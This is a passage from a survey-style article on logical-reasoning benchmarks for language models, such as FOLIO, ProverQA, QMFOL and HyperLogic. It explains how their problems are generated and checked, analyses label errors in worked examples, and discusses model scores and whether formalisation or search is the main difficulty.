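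For example, GPT-4 missed a chain of deductions in one HybLogic story. In the story, employees who are good at time management are efficient, efficient employees perform better than others, and those who perform better have more chances of promotion. James, whom the story treats as an employee, does not have more chances, so he does not perform better, is not efficient and is not good at time management. The claim that he exercises every week and is good at time management is therefore False, but GPT-4 answered Unknown.

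These results are out of date. *HyperLogic* reports that in 2026 three leading models scored between 84.5% and 86.0% on a sample of 200 FOLIO problems. The benchmark therefore hardly separates them any more.

### Proofs written by people

FOLIO labels each conclusion but gives no argument for it. *P-FOLIO* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) adds 1,430 proofs in English. Six annotators with a background in logic wrote them step by step, recording each new statement, the one or two earlier statements it follows from and the rule of inference. The proofs have up to 20 steps, and 26% have more than five. Annotators sometimes wanted to use rules that seemed valid but were not, so they had to verify any unusual rule with a solver before using it. They also checked one another's work in pairs.

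One of the stories is about the LaLaurie House. It has these premises:

- No mansion houses are in urban areas, but all skyscrapers are.
- Every creepy haunted house is a mansion house.
- Every building that is terrifying on Halloween is a creepy haunted house.
- The LaLaurie House is creepy and haunted or terrifying on Halloween.

The conclusion to judge is that if the house is either a skyscraper or a creepy haunted house, it is not a mansion house. Whichever part of the last premise is true, the house is creepy and haunted, which makes it a mansion house. Mansion houses are never in urban areas, so it is not a skyscraper. The "if" part of the conclusion is therefore true and the "then" part is false, which makes the conclusion False. The annotator's proof has 14 steps, and the first eight show that the house is not a skyscraper. Those eight are needed only because "either … or" is exclusive,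 so the "if" part would be false if the house were both.

The longer proofs showed where GPT-4 began to fail. It answered most questions correctly when the human proof had one to five steps, about half when the proof had six to ten, and none when the proof had 16 or more. Reading its arguments also showed that 10.7% of its correct answers came with incorrect reasoning.

Human-written proofs also contain mistakes. The proof for the LaLaurie House cites a tenth step that is missing from the published version, and its sixth step cites the fifth where it needs the fourth. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, found that such mistakes are common. They used a language model to translate the steps of 386 proofs into logic, and Z3 to test whether each step followed from the statements it cited. Only 202 of the proofs passed every check, even though the study included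 only problems whose formulas already supported the label.

Most of the failed steps cited too few premises. Of the 1,305 steps that Z3 tested, 230 did not follow from the statements cited, but 191 of these did follow from the story's full set of premises. For example, one annotator concluded that some German politician had belonged to two parliaments, but cited only the premise about the parliaments and not the premise that he was a German politician. Ansari and Liza examined the remaining 39 steps by hand and attributed 21 to human reasoning errors and the other 18 to mistakes in the formulas.

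So the annotators seldom reasoned badly, but they often left out some of the premises they had relied on. This is a problem if researchers use the proofs to grade a model step by step, because a model that cites the right premises may differ from the human proof. Generated sets such as ProofWriter avoid this problem because the program records the facts and rules it uses.

### Exam questions without a formal check

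Experts were writing logic problems to test people long before FOLIO, and some benchmarks collect these problems. *ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) contains 6,138 multiple-choice questions, mostly from the GMAT and the LSAT, the admission tests for business and law schools. *LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) contains 8,678 questions from China's civil service examination, and five translators and three proofreaders produced its English version. The language is as natural as FOLIO's and the questions are demanding. Ten graduate students averaged 63% on a sample of ReClor, and three postgraduates averaged 86% on LogiQA.

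Many of these questions ask for something other than entailment. In one ReClor question, drivers who always use headlights where they are optional in good visibility have fewer collisions, but making headlights compulsory at all times doesn't reduce the total. The task is to choose the option that best resolves this discrepancy. The answer is that only very careful drivers use headlights when the law doesn't require it, which suggests that their caution, not the lights, prevents the collisions. This explanation doesn't follow from the passage, so a solver could not confirm it by testing for entailment. Only 4.6% of the questions in ReClor's test set ask what follows logically from the premises, while 11.7% ask about the flaw in an argument and 11.3% ask what would weaken it.

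LogiQA is closer to deduction. Liu and colleagues sort its test questions into five types, all of which they regard as deductive, while Han and colleagues, in the FOLIO paper, class the set as a mixture of forms of reasoning. One question shows how both descriptions can be reasonable. Its premise is that nobody who lives in dormitory area A is a textile worker, and its conclusion is that some employees of workshop B do not live in area A. The model has to find the missing premise, that some textile workers work in workshop B. A solver could confirm that this premise makes the argument valid. But the model has to work backwards from the conclusion to find it, whereas in FOLIO the model judges a conclusion from given premises.

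Neither set pairs its questions with formulas, so a solver can't check whether an official answer is wrong or a second option is defensible. The answers depend on the examiners' judgement, and Liu and colleagues rely on the examiners' expertise to ensure quality, which may be justified for an official examination. Careful writing by experts didn't keep out surface cues either. When Yu and colleagues gave five language models only the answer options from ReClor, the models averaged between 41.7% and 43.2% on the test set, where guessing would give 25%.

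## Generating the logic and borrowing richer wording

RuleTaker's English is stiff because its program fills three sentence patterns from a short list of words. A program can still generate the formulas and compute the label, but take its wording from a collection of real sentences or from a language model. If that works, the narrow language that Han and colleagues objected to comes from using templates, not from generating the logic automatically.

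Qi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*, argue this against both of the older approaches. They want a benchmark that can grow with little manual work, uses natural and varied language, includes formulas that a prover can check, and gives a chain of reasoning for every problem. In their comparison, the template benchmarks fail on language, while FOLIO fails on growth and on reasoning chains. (P-FOLIO had added proofs to FOLIO by then, but people had to write them.)

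### Real sentences in logical frames

*JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes its wording from a database of real sentences. It covers only propositional logic, in which a letter such as p stands for a whole sentence and connectives join the letters. This logic has no quantifiers, so the reasoning doesn't depend on "all" or "some".

The generator first builds an argument out of seven standard forms:

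| Form | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | p → q; p | q |
| Modus tollens | p → q; ¬q | ¬p |
| Hypothetical syllogism | p → q; q → r | p → r |
| Disjunctive syllogism | p ∨ q; ¬p | q |
| Reductio ad absurdum | p → q; p → ¬q | ¬p |
| Constructive dilemma | p ∨ q; p → r; q → s | r ∨ s |
| Disjunction elimination | p ∨ q; p → r; q → r | r |

The program draws a conclusion at random and picks an argument form that can produce it. It then derives some of the premises using further forms, until the argument has the required number of forms, which Chen and colleagues call its proof size. For example, if the conclusion is c and the required size is 2, the program might derive c by disjunctive syllogism from b ∨ c and ¬b, and then derive ¬b by modus ponens from a → ¬b and a. The remaining premises are b ∨ c, a → ¬b and a.

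Proof size differs from reasoning depth because an argument can branch. Of the 1,000 problems with proof size 7, only 21 contain a chain of seven steps.

In the second step, the program replaces each letter with a sentence from GenericsKB-Best, a database of about a million general statements, and words the connectives with expressions from a fixed list. The argument above could come out like this:

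| Formula | English |
|---|---|
| b ∨ c | It is a fact that either doors are solids or Japan is in Asia. |
| a → ¬b | Once we know that fertilizers contain phosphorus, we also know that the claim that doors are solids does not reflect reality. |
| a | The claim that fertilizers contain phosphorus holds true. |

The third step adds the statement to judge. If it repeats the conclusion ("Japan is in Asia"), the label is True, and if it negates the conclusion, the label is False. For Unknown, the program picks another sentence from the database on the same topic that doesn't occur in the argument. (This leaves a surface cue, since the content of a True or False statement always appears in the premises.)

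Many of the resulting statements are false in the real world. In this example, the premises imply that doors are not solids. Chen and colleagues did this deliberately, so that knowing about doors doesn't help a model answer.

The database gives JustLogic a large vocabulary, but nearly all of the variety is within sentences that can be represented by single letters. A model can replace "doors are solids" with b throughout without changing the logic. The logical expressions still come from a short list, with 16 for a plain statement, 15 for a negation, 11 for "if … then" and 8 for "or". JustLogic is therefore still a template benchmark, but with much larger slots. Even when a sentence contains a quantifier, as in "every soul is a candidate for immortality", no problem requires the model to apply it to a particular soul.

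A person can check every expression in a short list once, but some expressions are clearer than others. One negates a statement by saying that some people mistakenly believe it. GPT-4o treated such a premise as a report about a belief and did not conclude that the statement was false. Chen and colleagues reasonably count this as the model's mistake, because "mistakenly" implies that the belief is false. Another expression introduces a conditional with "One may reasonably assume that", which is weaker in ordinary English than the formula's plain "if … then", so a careful reader could hesitate over it.

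Chen and colleagues also checked the stored arguments with truth tables, which try every combination of true and false. The results agreed with the labels in 6,972 of the 7,000 problems. This is strong evidence that the labels fit the stored arguments, but it doesn't test whether the English wording matches those arguments.

*DivLogicEval* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also replaces letters with real sentences, but varies the wording within a problem. Its sentences come from SNLI and MNLI, two natural language inference datasets in which people have marked whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. When a letter occurs several times in a problem, the program can replace it with different sentences that it treats as having the same meaning. A model therefore has to recognise paraphrases as well as follow the logic.

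The logic comes from three patterns of inference. For example, if "A or B" implies C, then A alone implies C. A solver sorts the possible conclusions into those that follow and those that don't, and the program drops any that follow from a single premise. Each problem is a multiple-choice question that asks for the one option that follows, the one that doesn't, or a missing premise. GPT-3.5 wrote the sentence patterns for the connectives and corrected the grammar.

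Treating inference pairs as paraphrases is risky because one sentence can imply another without being implied by it. In one problem that Chung and colleagues print, two premises are that if a large crowd is waiting in line at a bus terminal, James and Ella killed a certain woman, and that she did not die because of what they did. It follows that there is no large crowd. One answer option is "People form a line, waiting for the bus", which the program treats as equivalent to the sentence about the crowd and therefore as contradicted. But a small group can also line up for a bus. The official answer is still right, because the question asks for the conclusion that doesn't follow. If the choices had been True, False and Unknown, the formulas would have given False where the text supports only Unknown.

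DivLogicEval has 12,589 problems, and Chung and colleagues reviewed GPT-3.5's corrections by hand for the 900 in the test set. Four graduate students who had passed a test on the symbolic version averaged 86.7% on 60 of the problems. Trained readers can therefore recover most of the labels, although the score doesn't separate their own mistakes from errors caused by the wording.

### Letting a language model write the text

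A language model can also write sentences to fit the formulas. Chen and colleagues considered this for JustLogic but judged the method still too unreliable for deduction, because models ignore instructions, invent facts and make invalid inferences. Qi and colleagues reduce the risk in their benchmark, ProverQA, by leaving the inferences to a prover and using Llama 3.1 70B only for the wording.

The model first writes a short background story using a random name for the character and a keyword from a dictionary database. The program then builds the logic backwards from the conclusion. For a character called Sawyer, the conclusion might be that he is a successful dancer. The program picks a rule that could lead to that conclusion, such as one whose conditions are charisma and good dance skills, and the solver Prover9 computes the truth values the conditions must have. The program can give a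 condition as a fact or support it with another rule, and it continues until the proof is long enough.

In the finished problem, Sawyer is a poet, and he is either a musician or a poet but not both, so he is not a musician. He is also a performer, and if he is a performer he is either skilled at dancing or a musician but not both, so he is skilled at dancing. Since he also has charisma, he is a successful dancer. Like human writing and unlike RuleTaker, the text varies its wording for the same predicate, using "skilled at dancing" in one rule and "has good dance skills" in another.

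The model writes two versions of each rule, one about everyone and one about the character, and keeps the general version only if it agrees with common sense. "Everyone is either a musician or a poet" does not, so that rule applies only to Sawyer. The program also adds distractors, some about other characters ("Alice is a poet") and some that look relevant but don't help reach the conclusion. ProverQA has 1,500 problems in three equal sets, which require 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 9 reasoning steps.

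A training experiment gives the approach some support. Qi and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 5,000 problems from their generator, and its accuracy on FOLIO rose from 63.6% to 68.6%. Training the same model on ProofWriter instead lowered its accuracy to 50.0%. ProverQA-style problems therefore seem closer to human-written ones. But the two training sets differ in both logic and wording, so the experiment doesn't show which made the difference.

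Qi and colleagues describe three automatic checks. Prover9 confirms that the formulas give the intended label, the program looks for repeated predicates and conflicts with common sense, and a simple rule checks that the entities in a formula also appear in its sentence. None of these checks tests whether the sentence means the same as the formula, so a sentence can pass even if it mentions the right entities and properties but connects them wrongly.

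This happens in a problem that Qi and colleagues print as an example from the hard set. The premises include:

- Buster is either obedient or playful, but not necessarily both.
- Buster is either playful or loving (or both).

Other premises establish that Buster is obedient. The official proof concludes that he is therefore not playful, and so must be loving, which makes "Buster is loving" True. The proof needs the first premise to exclude both, but "not necessarily both" allows both. Buster may be obedient and playful, and then nothing makes him loving. The label that follows from the text is Unknown. (The proof also applies a rule about dogs to Buster without a premise that he is one.)

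A problem that Qi and colleagues used as a worked example in their prompts has the opposite error. One premise says that a woman called Paola has either mathematical skill or an artistic inclination, then adds "but surprisingly, she is actually both". Other premises imply that she has practical skills and rule out having both practical and mathematical skills, so the premises contradict each other. The formula was presumably an ordinary "or" that allows both, which the model reworded to say that both are true. Two printed examples can't give an error rate, but the three checks would miss errors of this kind.

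*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also builds its formulas backwards and has a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, word them. Each of its 900 problems has between 2 and 19 different proofs, and the task is to find them all. Prover9 filters the formulas, and human annotators check the text. In one story, a rule applies when private grant funding "does not trigger study completion". The formula negates "if the team received the funding, it completed the study", which in logic means that the team received the funding and did not complete the study. In English, the phrase also fits a team that completed the study for some other reason. The story's conclusion still follows, because one of its proofs doesn't use the rule.

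### How QMFOL builds a problem

Zheng and colleagues raise the same concern about ProverQA, that nobody has confirmed that its translation into English preserves the logic. Their own generator, QMFOL, checks for this. It also gives finer control over difficulty than the earlier generators because it uses the simpler monadic first-order logic. Each predicate in this logic describes one thing at a time, so it can express "x is registered" but not "x is taller than y".

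The generator starts with a single predicate, P0, and a required depth and width. To add depth, it makes a chain of rules, with one new predicate for each step. To add width, it picks a rule at random and adds a new predicate to it, either as a condition joined by "and" or as an alternative in the conclusion joined by "or".

With depth 2 and width 1, the chain is P0 → P1 and P1 → P2. Suppose the program then picks the second rule and adds P3 as a condition. Here, P0 → P1 is short for ∀x (P0(x) → P1(x)), and the predicates describe students.

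| | Formula | English |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | P0 → P1 | Every student who has paid the fee is registered. |
| Rule 2 | (P1 ∧ P3) → P2 | Every student who is registered and has passed the exam is eligible to graduate. |
| Implicit rule | (P0 ∧ P3) → P2 | Every student who has paid the fee and has passed the exam is eligible to graduate. |

The implicit rule combines all the others. Its conditions are the predicates that no rule concludes, here P0 and P3, and its conclusion is the predicate that no rule uses as a condition, P2. If several predicates qualify for the conclusion, "or" joins them. Suppose a student has paid the fee and passed the exam. Rule 1 makes the student registered. Rule 2 then makes the student eligible to graduate, because the student is registered and has passed the exam. A model needs both rules to derive the implicit rule, and in a larger problem it needs all of them.

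The generator leaves the implicit rule out of the premises and uses it to make facts and conclusions with known labels. It can state one of the conditions, such as P0, as a fact about everyone, as in "every student has paid the fee." The implicit rule then reduces to P3 → P2, which must be true. This gives the first two rows below.

| Label | Facts added to the two rules | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
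| True | Every student has paid the fee. | Every student who has passed the exam is eligible to graduate. |
| False | Every student has paid the fee. | Some student has passed the exam and is not eligible to graduate. |
| Unknown | Every student has paid the fee. Every student is eligible to graduate. | Every student has passed the exam. |

The True conclusion is that all students who passed the exam are eligible, and the False conclusion is its negation, that at least one of them isn't. The Unknown conclusion is the reverse inference, from being eligible to having passed. It is Unknown because passing is part of one route to eligibility, and the rules don't exclude other routes.

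The generator can also make Unknown problems from rules whose conclusions contain "or". Suppose rule 2 ended "is eligible to graduate or is awaiting an appeal", and every student had paid the fee and passed the exam. It would follow that each student is eligible or awaiting an appeal, but not that every student is eligible, so that claim would be Unknown.

This recipe gives the conclusions for each label a distinct form. As Zheng and colleagues define them, True conclusions keep what is left of the implicit rule, while False ones join conditions and negated outcomes with "and". A model could in principle learn to recognise the form instead of reasoning. GPT-5.4 evidently didn't do so with its reasoning mode off, since it answered Unknown to 87.7% of the False problems. Even with reasoning on, it once answered Unknown about an animal with three properties because the premises didn't establish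 that such an animal exists, when in fact they ruled it out.

Finally, the generator can add up to 20 distractor rules. It makes some by copying a rule and replacing one predicate with a new one, which produces rules such as "Every student who is registered and holds a scholarship is eligible to graduate". No premise establishes who holds a scholarship, so this rule doesn't help with the conclusion. The generator makes other distractors by linking an existing predicate to between one and four new ones.

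The published benchmark combines four depths and four widths (5, 10, 15 and 20), three labels, five distractor counts and four topics, giving 960 combinations with three problems each. Researchers can therefore change the depth while keeping everything else the same, which they can't do in ProverQA.

In QMFOL, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking writes the text. Given a topic such as food or universities, it chooses what x stands for, assigns a meaning to each predicate and turns every formula into a numbered sentence. Its instructions require the meanings to be positive and independent of one another, and they prescribe openings such as "For every" followed by the kind of thing x stands for. The model supplies new content, but the connecting words stay close to a template, so the sentences are much more regular than ProverQA's.

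The same model then translates the text back into formulas, and the solver Vampire recomputes the label, in a round-trip check like SATBench's. If the label has changed, the model writes the text again. The program discards the problem after a set number of failures.

### What the round-trip check can miss

The check compares labels, not formulas, so it can miss a dropped condition. If the model writes rule 2 as "Every student who is registered is eligible to graduate", all three problems in the table keep their labels and pass.

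Their labels are correct for the text as written, but the text is easier than its recorded difficulty suggests because it has lost the extra condition that gave it width 1. Such errors therefore affect QMFOL's difficulty measurements more than its labels. A stricter check could use the solver to test whether the original and recovered formulas are equivalent, after matching up their predicates. This is feasible in principle because monadic first-order logic, unlike full first-order logic, is decidable, meaning that a method exists that always reaches an answer.

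Wrong labels can go undetected when two translation errors cancel out, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the model reverses rule 2 and writes that every student who is eligible to graduate is registered and has passed the exam. If it reverses the sentence again when translating it back into logic, the solver receives the original formula and returns True. But a reader of the English can't conclude that students who pass are eligible, so the right answer is Unknown.

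Two unrelated errors would rarely cancel out like this. More plausibly, the same misunderstanding affects both translations, because the same model produces them. A model that uses "but not necessarily both" to exclude both, as in the problem about Buster, might also interpret the phrase that way when translating back. Using a different model to translate back should help, for the same reason that *HyperLogic* uses agents from two model families, although different models can share misreadings too.

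To see how often errors get through, Zheng and colleagues inspected 50 problems by hand and found no inconsistencies. With a sample that small, the error rate could still be as high as about 6%, or some 170 of the 2,880 problems. The hand inspection of SATBench, which uses a similar check, found wrongly translated clauses.

The models' scores provide better evidence about the labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which took no part in writing or checking the problems, gave the official answer to 99.03% of them, disagreeing on only about 28. Unless Gemini often misreads the text in the same way as DeepSeek, very few of the labels can be wrong. The score also means that the best models have nearly saturated the benchmark, at least at the published depths and widths.

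Some of the remaining disagreements may concern what the words mean. Under one premise in a mathematics problem, every natural number is a multiple of 2, and the conclusion, labeled Unknown, is that no natural number is a Mersenne number. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking answered True, reasoning that Mersenne numbers have the form 2ⁿ − 1 and are therefore odd. Zheng and colleagues count this as an improper use of outside knowledge. They are right if only the stated premises count, but the definition of a Mersenne number is arguably part of what the sentence means. The instructions asked for predicates with independent meanings, but "multiple of 2" and "Mersenne number" are not independent. A round trip can't reveal this because the solver treats both as arbitrary symbols.

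Over thousands of problems, the check may also favour wording that language models translate easily, which is a drawback for a method meant to make the language richer. A sentence such as "No registered student who passes the exam is denied eligibility" expresses rule 2 correctly, but a model is more likely to mistranslate it than a plain "if … then" sentence. If the mistranslation changes the label, the program discards a good text and keeps generating new ones until the model can parse one. Zheng and colleagues don't measure this effect. They report that GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B often departed from the assigned predicate meanings in early trials and needed repeated regeneration, so the amount of text that the check rejects depends heavily on the translator. Because each combination of depth, width and distractors has the same number of problems, rejections can't make long problems rarer, but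 they can still make their wording plainer.

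## Writing the text first and deriving answers with solvers

When a problem fails its round-trip check, QMFOL rewrites the text. Benchmark builders who write the text first correct the formula instead, because they regard it as an interpretation of the text. On this view, the text should come first because choosing a faithful formalisation is part of the reasoning that a benchmark should test.

Ordinary text doesn't come with predicates. To formalise a rule about payments from a fund, the reader has to work out which payments it covers, when it starts and stops, and whether the text lists every possible case. People make mistakes even on much simpler tasks. Barker-Plummer, Dale and Cox, in *Using edit distance to analyse errors in a natural language to logic*, collected 2.3 million student translations of English sentences into propositional logic, and about 12% were wrong. Philosophers also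 disagree about what makes a formalisation adequate. Peregrin and Svoboda, in *Criteria for logical formalization*, criticise an earlier account that treats formalisation as a kind of semantic analysis.

*HyperLogic* is the main benchmark built on this view. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) first posted it in May 2026 as *LLMEval-Logic* and have since changed its design, including how it gets its answers. In the first version, they argued that models fail to identify the logical relations, types and quantifiers in a text long before they reach the theoretical limits of computation.

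### From a short problem to a hard one

Undergraduates trained in logic wrote 228 short problems in Chinese, which serve as seeds for the harder ones. A problem from the first version gives an idea of the style. A composer can add a trumpet, a horn, an alto horn and a tuba to a passage, under these rules:

1. If the horn is in, the tuba is in.
2. The alto horn is in if and only if the trumpet is in and the horn is out.
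3. If the tuba is in, the alto horn is out.
4. Either the trumpet or the tuba is in, but not both.
5. The trumpet and the alto horn are not both in.
6. The trumpet and the horn are not both out.

If the trumpet is in, the tuba is out (rule 4), so the horn is out (rule 1), so the alto horn is in (rule 2), which rule 5 forbids. The trumpet must be out. Then the tuba is in (rule 4), the horn is in (rule 6), and the alto horn is out (rule 2), so the only possible combination is horn and tuba.

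Leading models solve most of the seed problems, so four AI agents rewrite them. One agent explains why a problem is easy and plans a harder version, another writes the new background, a third writes the questions, and a fourth reviews the result. None of them produces an answer, although the first version had an agent that wrote solutions.

The agents have to work in words, because their instructions ban logical symbols, propositional letters and any shorthand that resembles a formula. The planning agent also may not read a formalisation of the seed. The reviewer can reject a background as vague only if it describes two situations that both fit the text but give different answers, or names the missing rule and explains how it would change the answer.

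For the Hard problems, the agents choose from a catalogue of 20 strategies. Some make the truth of one character's statement depend on another's, or set a quota that links many separate choices. Another is to ask for a minimal set of conflicting rules. For example, if the composer had no tuba, rules 1, 2, 4 and 5 could not all hold, but dropping any one of them would remove the conflict.

One agent picks logical structures from the catalogue before another agent writes the background, so the text does not strictly come first. The process still differs from QMFOL's, since no formula exists at that stage and the formalisation has to start from the finished text. People wrote only the seeds, and language models wrote most of the text that the tested models read.

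### Two formalisations of every problem

Two models from different families then independently formalise each finished problem as a Python program that lists the unknowns, gives each one a finite set of possible values and states the rules as constraints. A complete choice of values that satisfies every constraint is called a world. In the orchestra problem, each of the four instruments is in or out, which gives 16 combinations, and only one of them is a world.

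Solvers compute the answers from these programs. Some questions ask whether something is possible, meaning it holds in at least one world, or necessary, meaning it holds in all of them. Others ask for a list of worlds or a count. Because the choices are finite, a solver can in principle settle every question, which isn't true of first-order logic in general. If a problem has no worlds, *HyperLogic*'s programs treat nothing as necessary, whereas in standard logic inconsistent premises entail everything.

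If the text leaves a fact open, that fact is true in some worlds and false in others. The formalisers must not add "unknown" as a third value, because that would remove worlds that are consistent with the text.

Each constraint has to cite the sentences that support it, and a program reports any text that nobody has accounted for. This check finds sentences that were overlooked, but it can't detect whether a cited sentence was misread.

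### Finding misread rules by looking at worlds

To find misreadings, Zhang and colleagues examine the worlds that a formalisation admits. Their software describes some of these worlds using the text's wording, and an independent checker then looks for a sentence that rules them out. If a formaliser left out rule 5 of the orchestra problem, for example, the formalisation would admit a second world, with only the trumpet and the alto horn. The checker would find that rule 5 forbids this combination, so the formalisation must be missing a rule.

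Detecting unsupported restrictions requires a different test. The software removes one constraint at a time and examines the new worlds that appear. Suppose the text had never included rule 5, but a formaliser had assumed a trumpet and an alto horn would clash. Removing that constraint would again admit the world with those two instruments, but this time the checker would find no sentence that rules it out, so the formaliser must have invented the restriction. *Know Your Limits* (2026) reports similar inventions in legal reasoning, where models added unsupported assumptions about harm and about obligations that survive a contract.

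Removing a constraint doesn't always allow a new solution. Without rule 3, the answer is still horn and tuba, because the other rules already exclude everything else. But if a question removed rule 2, only rule 3 would keep the alto horn from joining the horn and tuba. The audit therefore also records whether a constraint matters under such hypothetical changes.

This method's main strength is that a concrete situation is easier to judge than a page of formulas. However, some problems have tens of thousands of worlds, so a checker can read only a small sample, and the checker may misread a sentence the same way the formalisers did.

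A human logic expert then reviews the text, both formalisations and their answers, with an AI agent helping to find and repair defects. The expert's findings differed according to whether the two formalisations had first given the same answer:

| Finding | Answers agreed | Answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Both formalisations correct | 58.7% | – |
| One needed correction | – | 81.1% |
| Both needed correction | 27.0% | 5.3% |
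| Same answer in different notation | – | 9.5% |
| Ambiguous text | 14.3% | 4.2% |

When the two formalisations gave different answers, usually only one of them was wrong. When they gave the same answer, both needed correction in 27.0% of cases. Some of those answers may still have been correct, because a formalisation can contain a mistake that doesn't change the answer. But a pipeline that accepted every agreed answer would have kept all these faulty formalisations, along with the ambiguous texts.

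A language model used as a judge can also miss such errors. Kim and colleagues describe a case from FOLIO in which DeepSeek-R1 formalised "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. Its reasoning included this interpretation, but the judge didn't detect the change in meaning. Experts may also overlook misreadings, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some may remain in the published answers.

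### How models did

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models scored between 83.9% and 89.8% on the seeds and between 44.6% and 77.6% on the 195 Base problems. On the 100 Hard problems, none scored above 16% when answering directly, but the best reached 57.0% when allowed to write and run code.

The models did about as well on the seeds, the most purely text-first part of the benchmark, as leading models do on FOLIO. The difficulty came from the rewriting, which adds more cases to track and more rules that interact, rather than from writing the text first.

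With only 100 Hard problems, the margin of error on a score of 57.0% is about ten percentage points either way, so small differences between models mean little. All the problems are in Chinese, and nobody knows yet whether the results would be the same in another language. Two of the tested models also produced the formalisations behind the answers. If one of them misread a problem and the expert missed the mistake, that model could get credit for repeating it. DeepSeek V4 Pro was both a tested model and the judge of every answer, which could also bias the results, though it had little room for discretion on the Hard problems because their answers are numbers, yes-or-no values or lists.

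### Whether formalisation is the hard part

To see why models failed on the Base problems, Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sort the wrong answers into nine categories. The table shows the three most relevant categories as percentages of each model's errors.

| Model | Missed valid cases | Included invalid cases | Misread the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.6 | 27.1 | 20.1 |
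| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7 | 11.8 | 26.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 49.7 | 13.8 | 15.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 44.6 | 16.2 | 11.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.4 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.4 | 16.7 | 15.3 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 44.0 | 16.8 | 14.0 |

Missed and extra cases account for between half and almost two thirds of each model's errors, and misread rules account for at most about a quarter. This is some evidence against the claim that formalisation is the hard part, because the models seem to have interpreted most of the rules correctly but then made mistakes about what the rules allow.

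However, the categories may understate misreading because they partly describe the wrong answer rather than its cause. Leaving out a rule lets in extra cases, and inventing one removes valid cases. The audit detects both mistakes through these extra or missing cases. In one Hard problem, for example, money in an escrow account is frozen for a period, and an earlier withdrawal must not take the balance below the frozen amount. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a program that applied this limit only if there had been an early payment. It counted 63,092 possible arrangements instead of the correct 55,002. The answer includes thousands of invalid cases, but the cause was a badly formalised rule.

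The gain from tools suggests that search is a large part of the difficulty, because a model that writes code still has to formalise the text but can leave the computer to go through the cases. Zhang and colleagues also gave the models a library that does the searching once they have stated the constraints. Compared with writing ordinary code, this raised average accuracy by only 2.5 to 4.8 points for twelve of the fifteen strategies they report. On questions about minimal sets of conflicting rules, accuracy was 15.3% with or without the library. Once models can run code, most of their remaining errors probably come from how they set up the problem, including how they formalise the rules and the question.

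In tests of formalisation alone, scenarios with many rules are evidently much harder for models than single sentences. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) gave models single sentences from a generator, together with the symbols to use, and OpenAI's o3 translated 95.3% of the sentences correctly. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) separates choosing the symbols from translating the sentence, and also reports that conversational models translate well once they have the symbols. The first version of *HyperLogic* supplied the symbols too but used whole scenarios, and the best model produced an acceptable formalisation for only 60.16% of problems. An acceptable formalisation had to give the right answer and satisfy a checklist written by experts.

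Some of that difficulty with formalisation comes from getting details wrong and doesn't involve any subtle choice about what the text means. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) compared models that answered scheduling problems and logic puzzles directly with models that wrote a program to find the answer. Writing a program gave worse results in 15 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. In 80 programs examined by hand, most of the errors in meaning were wrongly stated constraints, such as an incorrect meeting time.

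Formalisation is also hard to measure separately from search. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, asked models only to write a program, but in 85% of cases the models' reasoning included attempts to solve the problem. When placeholders hid the problem's values until the program ran, almost all of this behaviour disappeared and accuracy did not fall, so the models hadn't needed to solve the problems to formalise them.

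A model can also get better at formalisation without getting much better at judging arguments. Rabern and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate sentences into logic. Its translation accuracy rose from 8.3% to 95.0%, but its accuracy at choosing which conclusions follow rose only from 36.7% to 39.7%. The training may have taught it a format that didn't suit the second task, so this is weak evidence that the two skills are independent.

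A more direct test would be to give models *HyperLogic*'s audited constraints instead of the text. If scores on the Hard problems rose sharply, formalisation would be the main obstacle, and if they stayed as low, search would be. Han and colleagues made this comparison on FOLIO with GPT-4, and its score hardly changed.

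## How far the language differs and whether it changes the scores

Critics of generated benchmarks usually complain that their English is too narrow, and several teams have tried to measure this. In the table below, the word and structure counts for the first four benchmarks come from Schoelkopf and colleagues, who compared FOLIO with its predecessors. The reading grades and the word counts for JustLogic and LogiQA 2.0, a later version of LogiQA, come from Chen and colleagues. The last two columns come from Chung and colleagues, who looked only at test sets.

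| Benchmark | Different words | Sentence structures | Reading grade | Different words, test set only | Distance from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker | 101 | 48 | – | 67 | 4.29 |
| ProofWriter | 101 | 48 | 0.96 | – | – |
| LogicNLI | 1,077 | 30 | – | 241 | 4.62 |
| FOLIO | 4,351 | 76 | 18.75 | 1,140 | 2.77 |
| JustLogic | 10,557 | – | 20.55 | – | – |
| DivLogicEval | – | – | – | 6,748 | 1.87 |
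| LogiQA 2.0 | 10,004 | – | 17.10 | 13,546 | 1.32 |

FOLIO has 43 times as many different words as RuleTaker but only about 1.6 times as many sentence structures. LogicNLI has over ten times as many different words as RuleTaker but fewer sentence structures.

### What the counts leave out

A sentence structure, in this count, is the shape of a sentence's formula, whatever its predicates and names happen to be. The number therefore describes the logic of the sentences and not their wording. Consider four ways to state a rule about ferries:

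- Every ferry that carries cars has a ramp.
- A ferry carries cars only if it has a ramp.
- No ferry carries cars without a ramp.
- Unless it has a ramp, a ferry doesn't carry cars.

An annotator could give all four sentences the formula ∀x (Cars(x) → Ramp(x)). A benchmark that used them all would gain one logical structure and a few words, but its readers would have to interpret "only if", "without" and "unless". Changing the topic from ferries to glaciers would enlarge the vocabulary just as easily without giving readers anything new to work out.

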